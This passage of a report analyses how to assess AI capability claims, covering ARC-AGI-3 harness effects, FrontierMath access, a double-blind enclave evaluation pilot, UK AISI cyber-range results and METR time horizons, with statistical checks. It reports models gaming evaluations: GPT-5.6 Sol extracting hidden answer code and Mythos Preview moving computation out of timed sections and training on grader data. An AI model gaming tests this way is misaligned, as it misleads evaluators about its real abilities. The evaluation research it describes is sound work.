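| GPT-5.6 Sol | With OpenAI's context management | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | With OpenAI's context management | Semi-private | 99.9% |

The fairest comparison uses the Standard harness for both models. Astra is then about 55 points ahead of Sol, if the harness didn't change between the two tests. With OpenAI's context management for both, the lead is about 62 points, but this figure compares Sol on public games with Astra on hidden ones. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% gives a lead of 92 points, but much of it comes from the harness.

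The 62.7% is also the better figure for comparing Astra with another company's model, because ARC Prize can give both the same interface. But OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, so an interface that discards that reasoning may hold them back more than it would a rival trained differently.

The 99.9% is evidence of what Astra can do with the harness, or set of tools, that OpenAI built for it, which is closer to how customers use the model. The score isn't much use for ranking the best models, because it leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. Even with its reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% with this harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that an older model, Claude Opus 5, also solved every level with a custom harness. Although this is a company's claim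 about its own product and not an ARC Prize result, it is a reason to doubt that only Astra can get a near-perfect score with special tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for using the 99.9% to announce the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI.

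The comparison on the Standard harness also has weaknesses. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so readers can't tell how much a score would vary between runs. Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and only 17.5% with a little, which suggests that the scores are noisy or that the harness affects them in odd ways. The budgets may also have differed. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but each of the twelve Astra runs in its table cost more than $17,000, and the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000. If ARC Prize held Sol to the cap, Astra's budget was more than twice as large. ARC Prize had also sent games to OpenAI's servers when it tested the older models, so any leak would have helped Astra but not Sol. These problems are unlikely to account for a gap of 55 points, but they make its exact size uncertain.

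### FrontierMath and the question of ownership

A developer may have a test's questions even if an outside organisation wrote them and kept them from the public. This happened with FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024.

The paper on FrontierMath first acknowledged OpenAI's support in a version dated 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its model o3. In January 2025, after contributors and other researchers had raised questions, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set. Epoch remained free to test any model and publish the results.

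Epoch also admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It said in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that its contract had limited what it could disclose. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. Even a developer that kept such a promise could use the test to choose among several versions of a model or to adjust the prompts until the score went up.

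The held-out set was meant to let Epoch check OpenAI's scores independently. If a model does much better on the problems OpenAI has than on equally hard held-out problems, OpenAI's access has probably inflated the score. If the results are similar, such inflation is less likely. Epoch could also give the held-out problems to an older and a newer model to see whether the claimed gap appears there too.

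In January 2025, however, Epoch's held-out set was still unfinished. In *bruce's shortform*, the forum user bruce collected Epoch's statements and pointed out that some readers had wrongly taken them to mean that the set already existed. Epoch planned a set of 50 problems, and OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. That is weaker than keeping the questions secret, because a company could still have its staff or its models work on them.

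A set of 50 is also small. Suppose a model solves 25% of 250 problems that OpenAI has, and Epoch wants to know whether it does worse on 50 held-out ones. If the true success rate is the same on both, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 percentage points. The model would have to score below about 12% on the held-out problems before chance became an unlikely explanation. A held-out set of this size could expose a badly inflated score but would miss a modest advantage.

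### How the double-blind pilot worked

A technical solution is to run the test so that neither side can see the other's material. Google DeepMind announced a pilot of this kind on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested a Google model with prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) tested the same model with its own prompts. The non-profit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that coordinates such tests.

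In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried a small early version of the method with PySyft. They used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing secrets.

Both trials used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the operator can't read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature comes from a genuine chip. While the enclave is running, the chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the cloud company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data.

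The chip also signs a report, called an attestation, on the software that the enclave is running. For each layer of software, the report contains a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters that layer. The attestation matters because encryption alone doesn't stop a program inside the enclave from sending the secrets out.

Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

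1. The developer gets the weights and the code for running the model ready. The evaluator prepares the questions and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One side rents the enclave and starts it with suitable system software and PySyft. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side requests an attestation and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. The request includes a one-time number that the reply must contain, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
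4. If the two sides' programs have to work together closely, each can upload a dummy model or dummy questions for the other to practise with.
5. The developer uploads the real weights and code, and the evaluator uploads the real questions and code. Both use encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. Either may black out passages that contain trade secrets, but PySyft's tools then check that those passages use only approved operations, such as adding arrays of numbers, which can't send data out.
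7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

In the general design, the evaluator receives only summary scores before the enclave shuts down. In the pilot, however, AVERI decrypted the model's answers itself, and its staff judged them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and that neither evaluator could see the weights.

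AVERI's prompts came from a reserve of AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. AILuminate tests whether models respond safely to requests involving dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and self-harm. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* reports that the official test has 12,000 private prompts per language, but the pilot used only a selection from the reserve. Singapore AISI's prompts were designed to elicit content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

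Trask and colleagues did not publish the number of prompts, the model's scores or the cost of the pilot. They put the computing overhead of an enclave at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 article on Nvidia's technical blog, not their own measurement. They say the main burden was human work, especially legal agreements and code review.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was already public. The prompts tested safety rather than capability, so the pilot provides no evidence that any model is more capable than another. It does show that a company will load the weights of a commercial model into an enclave and let outsiders test it with secret questions. The same procedure could be used to compare a withheld model with its predecessor if the developer loaded both and the evaluator gave them the same questions and token budget.

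### What the evaluator still has to trust

An evaluator who uses an enclave has to trust the chip's manufacturer to keep its certification keys safe, and outsiders cannot inspect the lowest layers of the chip's software. Trask and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because every customer gets the same low-level software, which makes it hard to target one of them. They say the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection.

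In the pilot, however, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluators couldn't rebuild the operating system from its source code and get the same hash, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Google also found it too difficult to run Gemini without proprietary code, so nobody could inspect all of that code or check it against the list of approved operations. AVERI knew about this and accepted it. The announcement by Isaac and colleagues describes cryptographic proof that Google couldn't see the prompts, but for now that proof depends partly on trusting Google. A developer could reduce this dependence by using another company's cloud and having someone else verify the attestation.

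Even a perfect enclave can't establish that the developer loaded the right model. The evaluator approves the code but isn't allowed to see the weights, so a developer that wanted to support a claim about capability could load a stronger version than the one in its system card. The evaluator can check the predecessor by comparing its answers with those of the public model. For the withheld model, Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identification number that reveals nothing else about it. A developer could also publish a hash of the weights on the day it makes its claim, so that the enclave could check that the uploaded file matches. Outsiders would still have to trust that the developer's own benchmark scores came from the same file.

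The pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models need many processors working together. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to such clusters but haven't yet demonstrated it on them.

Finally, a hidden test may have faulty questions that only its owner can find. OpenAI could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench because the tasks were public, and anyone who disagreed could look at them too. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recommend keeping the questions and answers private but publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Otherwise, a test that mostly requires programming could be mistaken for a test of general intelligence. They also warn that companies that both write private tests and sell services to AI developers have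 a conflict of interest.

Human trials can provide some of that evidence. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that each task in ARC-AGI-2, the version before the games, was solved by at least two people without special training. This rules out impossible tasks like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. The trials don't show that a model with a higher score will be better at other work, and ARC Prize cautions that even the newer games, with their fixed rules and goals, don't represent the complexity of the real world.

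## Government tests before release: the UK AI Security Institute on Mythos Preview

The best early outside source on what Mythos Preview, a withheld model, can do is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, not Singapore's institute with the same initials). AISI had access to the model before release and published its findings in April 2026 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Google's double-blind pilot, by contrast, tested the safety of a public model.

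The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. It has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023 and had tested more than 30 leading systems by the end of 2025. The department's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025.

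These older results make AISI's report useful for judging whether Mythos Preview is better than its predecessor. AISI had published a study of seven other models on its two simulated networks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it can't have designed those tests to make the model look good.

### How independent the test was

AISI chose the tasks and ran the models itself. It used to adapt public hacking challenges, but began to build its own because, as Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the public ones were too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced models. Custom tasks are also less likely to be in a model's training data. On its main simulation, AISI gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same number of attempts and the same token budget.

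Scoring left little room for judgement, because a model either reaches a target or doesn't, but it might reach the target in a way the testers didn't intend. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The April report doesn't mention a check for cheating, so readers can't tell whether cheating affected one model's scores more than the other's.

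Anthropic supplied the model and so decided which checkpoint AISI tested. AISI describes its work with developers as voluntary collaboration, and doesn't state in its April report whether Anthropic could have objected to publication. Few organisations could repeat the test, because it requires access to both the simulated network and the model.

### The April results

AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI has 95 of these challenges at four levels of difficulty, and it built the advanced ones with the security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular.

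The easier levels no longer separate the best models. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives Mythos Preview scores of roughly 95% and 85% on the two lowest levels, estimated from AISI's chart and similar to those of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on these tasks and 50 million on the two harder levels, where Mythos Preview averaged around 93% on practitioner tasks and 73% on expert tasks over five runs. Before April 2025, no model had completed an expert task.

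AISI published a similar chart some weeks later, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives these expert-level scores from it:

| Model | Expert tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

Mythos Preview scores 68.6% here instead of 73%, and The Decoder doesn't explain the change. The model is still 20 points ahead of Opus 4.7, Anthropic's public successor to Opus 4.6. All four percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each. If so, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview differ by three successes in 105 attempts, which is well within chance. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 is also less certain than it would be with 105 independent attempts, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

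The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company with about 20 machines. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and it succeeds if it takes the data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

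AISI gave Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview finished three times. It was the first model to finish, so Opus 4.6 must have failed all ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

Mythos Preview didn't finish AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads to the controls. AISI therefore doesn't treat the failure as evidence that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

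### What three successes in ten can prove

Three successes against none looks like a clear win, but ten attempts per model is a small sample. Suppose the two models were equally good and that three of the 20 attempts were going to succeed. The probability that all three would happen to be Mythos Preview's is

(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) ≈ 0.105.

It would have been just as surprising if all three had been Opus 4.6's, and counting both possibilities gives a two-sided probability of about 0.21. This is the p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small sets of successes and failures. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out chance.

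The data are compatible with a wide range of gaps between the models, so the p-value of 0.21 doesn't show that they are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview and from 0% to 31% for Opus 4.6. With ten attempts each, Mythos Preview would have needed five successes to bring the p-value below 0.05. Twice as many attempts at the same success rates would also have been enough, since six successes in 20 against none in 20 gives a p-value of 0.02.

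The average number of steps uses more of the evidence because it includes progress in failed attempts. But much of the six-step gap comes from the same three successes. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make 220 in total, and the three finished attempts account for 96 of those. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6. This comparison is slightly biased against Mythos Preview, since it drops Mythos Preview's three best attempts and none of Opus 4.6's. Still, it suggests that most of Mythos Preview's attempts stalled not far beyond where Opus 4.6 typically did.

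AISI doesn't give standard errors for the averages, but readers can calculate a minimum for Mythos Preview's. Three of its attempts reached 32 steps and the other seven averaged 18, so the standard deviation is at least 7 steps and the standard error at least 2.2. If Opus 4.6's attempts varied as much, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 3.1 steps. The actual difference, six steps, is just under twice that, so chance is an unlikely explanation but still possible. Steps also differ in difficulty, so averaging 22 steps rather than 16 doesn't mean Mythos Preview is 22/16 times as capable.

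AISI also plotted the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens used, with a shaded band from each model's worst attempt to its best. Readers can use these curves to compare the models at the same token budget and check whether the new model did better only because it was allowed to write more. The curves also show that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens. AISI expects it would have got further with a larger budget, so the three successes are not an upper limit. The curves don't add independent data, because each one follows the same ten attempts from start to finish.

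The curves for some older models are harder to interpret. AISI made 15 attempts with Opus 4.5 up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so a bend in its curve at 10 million could come from the change in sample. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 don't have this problem because all their attempts had the full budget.

AISI noted that the ranges have no active defenders or defensive software and do not penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. It concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. These limits matter less for the comparison with Opus 4.6, which faced the same undefended network. They could still distort the comparison if one model sets off more alarms than the other, because defenders would stop that model sooner.

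### A stronger checkpoint and a public rival

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Anthropic had also given this checkpoint to its partners.

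Anyone who cites AISI on Mythos Preview's capabilities therefore has to specify the checkpoint. Neither report identifies the checkpoint that produced the scores in Anthropic's system card. The newer checkpoint strengthens the case that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6, because its six successes against none for Opus 4.6 give a p-value of about 0.01. The case that the newer checkpoint improved on the earlier one is weaker, because six successes against three give a p-value of 0.37. Most of the evidence for that improvement therefore comes from Cooling Tower.

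According to the same report, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts on The Last Ones, as many as the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The Decoder had earlier reported two in ten from AISI's first test of GPT-5.5. So within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the publicly available GPT-5.5 had matched the result that had made Mythos Preview unique on this range, though only the newer Mythos checkpoint had solved Cooling Tower.

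AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards separately and got round them with a method that took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. Evidence that GPT-5.5 had the ability therefore doesn't establish whether an ordinary customer could have got the same help from it.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), reported that four publicly released closed models had solved The Last Ones range by July, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI also jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which completed the range once.

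| Model | Reported in | Finished The Last Ones | p-value against Opus 4.6's 0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April | 3 of 10 | 0.21 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 0.21 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Most successful public closed model | July | 7 of 10 | 0.003 |

Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, barely further than Opus 4.6 did in April. Only one of the two has solved the range, but that difference could easily be luck. The phrase "first model to solve" can likewise falsely suggest a sharp boundary between models.

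### Faster than the trend, but by how much?

In its May report, AISI also examined whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the general pace of progress. It compared models by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model can complete it at a stated success rate. AISI's version covers single cyber tasks at a success rate of 80%, with 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates of the time for the rest.

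In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raises the estimated growth per year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the software tasks of the research non-profit METR.

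Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and announced Mythos Preview in April. At the February rate, two months of progress would lengthen the horizon by about a third. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend, but it couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI also couldn't measure the size of the jump. Only six tasks in the suite take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, so the data can't show whether its time horizon is slightly or far beyond 12 hours. AISI kept the low token limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

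### Opposing readings of the same report

Some journalists took the April report as confirmation of Anthropic's warnings. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* used the word "unprecedented" in its headline, though AISI's report doesn't. The magazine also covered an open letter in which two ministers urged company boards to prioritize cybersecurity. The Decoder was more cautious, saying the results at least partly supported Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. It also mentioned critics who thought the gains over earlier models were too small to justify such tight restrictions.

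Scepticism about Mythos Preview grew after the GPT-5.5 results. The Decoder reported AISI's view that the skills first seen in Mythos Preview were a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding, and suggested that Anthropic's extra caution had been unnecessary. By mid-May, The Decoder had taken a middle position that Mythos Preview might not be an unprecedented outlier but was the first publicly announced model with such advanced cyber skills.

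AISI's summary of the April results partly supports both the view that Mythos Preview was a large advance and the view that it followed an industry trend. It found "continued improvement" on the single challenges and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks, at a time when AI models were already getting better quickly. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Mythos Preview could be much better than Opus 4.6 even if the rest of the industry was about to reach the same level. The GPT-5.5 results are evidence only against the claim that Anthropic had a model nobody else could build.

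### Tests of unreleased models in the United States

The US government has similar access through CAISI, a centre within the standards agency NIST that has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In May 2026 NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards for these tests, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

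The public can learn from a count of evaluations that testing took place, but not what it showed about any particular model. CAISI's published results include those for two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. When CAISI published its Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July, the model was already available as a service, but Moonshot AI had not yet released the weights.

Access also limited that assessment. The two institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3. CAISI's overall score for the model comes from one benchmark with 41 tasks, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. On that benchmark, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the attacked program does, which is the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

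The British and American institutes had previously published joint tests of unreleased models, covering an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. Those models reached the public around the same time, so outsiders could soon try them.

### A harder range in December

AISI warned in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart, and it has since built a series of harder ones. The hardest so far, "Zero Energy", imitates a company that does sensitive research and has much stronger security. AISI took five months to build it, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The designers deliberately built in no route to the goal, so a model has to find one they didn't know about.

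On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run was cut short by a technical fault. This is far stronger evidence of a gap between generations than AISI had in April. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, the p-value for either comparison would be below 0.003.

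The two Astra models' successes don't distinguish them, so they have to be compared on speed and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some coverage, such as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, which was its fastest run.

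Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions public versions of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra with guardrails against cyberattacks, so these models were not withheld in the same sense as Mythos Preview. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute tested them with those safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers can't use the models in that form, so an outsider with a normal account can't repeat the test.

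The range was also easier than AISI had intended, because a configuration error gave the models access to protected internal systems from the start, though without login details. The machines had automated protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI nevertheless regards the results as a minimum, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Future versions will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, so that AISI can measure separately how well a model gets in and what it can do afterwards.

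## How large the gap is: time horizons and capability indices

A test that the newer model always passes and the older one always fails shows that the two differ, but not by how much. Anthropic made a claim about the size of the difference when it described Mythos Preview's abilities as "substantially beyond those of any model we have previously trained". To judge whether a gain is substantial, readers need a scale that covers many models, so they can see how much a new model usually improves on the last.

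A model can score higher than its predecessor on a capability index and still only be keeping up with the existing trend. Suppose the best score rises by 14 points a year. A model that appears two months after the previous leader should then score about two points higher. Only a much larger gain would show that it broke the trend.

People arguing about Mythos Preview have mostly used two scales, METR's version of the time horizon and Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

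### How METR measures a time horizon

Like the UK institute, METR rates tasks by how long a skilled human takes to complete them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of automatically scorable tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human time, it generally uses an expert's estimate.

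Each model then attempts every task several times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the decline. In a note from March, METR (2026) gives a formula for the probability p of success, which works out as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other success rate. At 80%, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

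A model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 should complete a one-hour task 82% of the time, a four-hour task 66% of the time and a 24-hour task 40% of the time. Its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. METR's results for Opus 4.6 were similar, with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes in March and an 80% horizon of roughly an hour and ten minutes.

Models usually finish a task several times faster than a human would, so neither number is the time a model can work alone. A model's success rate also varies from task to task near its 50% horizon. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours, the model always solved around a third of the tasks of similar length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

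### Twelve hours against "at least 16"

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval contains the 12 hours METR had measured for Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval for Opus 4.6 is even wider, from 5 to 66 hours. On these figures alone, the two models could be equally capable.

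The overlap between the two models' intervals makes the evidence for a difference look weaker than it is. To calculate an interval, METR repeatedly draws a random selection of its tasks and attempts, refits the curve each time and looks at how much the horizon varies. Most of the variation comes from which tasks are selected. This creates a lot of uncertainty about a model's true horizon, but much less about which of two models is better, because both models took the same tasks. A suite that happens to contain long tasks that suit AI models will raise both horizons. METR calculates each model's interval separately, so the intervals don't reflect this shared error.

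In January, after changing its testing software, METR (2026) reported results for the same models on the same tasks under the old and new versions. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes under the old software (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes under the new (39 to 150). The intervals overlap almost completely, but the difference was statistically significant when METR compared the scores task by task.

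A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for Mythos Preview. On a scale of natural logarithms, the two models' intervals correspond to standard errors of about 0.66 for Opus 4.6 and 0.48 for Mythos Preview. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.66² + 0.48² − 2ρ × 0.66 × 0.48).

If ρ = 0, Mythos Preview's horizon would have to be almost five times as long as its predecessor's for chance to be an unlikely explanation of the difference. If ρ = 0.9, which is only a guess, 1.8 times would be enough. The ratio of 16 hours to 12 is 1.3, below both thresholds, but 16 hours is a lower bound, so the real ratio may be much higher. Readers would learn more from a task-by-task comparison of the two models than from the two intervals.

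### Too few long tasks

METR could only give a lower bound because it had too few hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, a tester needs many tasks that the model fails. METR's suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take humans eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. On those five tasks, one more success raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

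The task lengths are uncertain too. METR has timed humans on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. By its analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, because the highest of a set of noisy estimates tend to be too high. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure.

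A handful of tasks can also change the result. METR has published about 15% of its suite, and when it left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model had done much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at optimisation tasks.

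A model's 50% horizon can fall when the model does better on very easy tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed such tasks. When METR changed the model's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve of success rate against task length shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon rose, as one would expect from better results, and nearly doubled to over two hours.

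Another advantage of the 80% horizon, for two models near the top of the suite, is that it falls at task lengths where METR has more data. But fitting other reasonable curves can raise it by up to 100% for recent models. The same curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

Revising a test suite can change the measured gap between two models, even if the models stay the same. On METR's original suite, Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes and GPT-5's was 138, a ratio of 2.1. After METR revised the suite in January, the horizons were 320 and 214 minutes, a ratio of 1.5.

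A given ratio between time horizons is also harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

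### When the model cheats

METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a model's time horizon can depend on the scoring rule. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the time horizon under two other rules.

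| Model | Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Standard method | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Mythos Preview (early) | Standard method | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

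Each way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success rewards the model for something other than the skill being tested. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

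Under the standard rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from June, looks slightly worse than Opus 4.6, from February. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Because its own test had stopped working, it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

Mythos Preview has cheated too, in two ways that Anthropic hadn't seen before in its own research tasks. It moved the computation out of the timed part of a program, and it trained a forecasting model on the data the grader was going to use. Anthropic excluded those runs from its scores.

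### Was Mythos Preview ahead of METR's trend?

METR estimated in January that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At these rates, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would grow to between 15 and 19 hours in the two months between the models. "At least 16 hours" therefore matches the trend, but it could also mean a horizon of 40 hours. The starting point is also uncertain. Lee notes that Opus 4.6 was itself above the earlier trend line, with twice the horizon of a model released two months before, and that nobody could tell whether this was real acceleration or a statistical artefact.

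METR also tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and the UK institute found that a later checkpoint was stronger at simulated cyberattacks. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluation reports, but none for Mythos Preview. Such a report would have been the natural place to explain how the versions differ.

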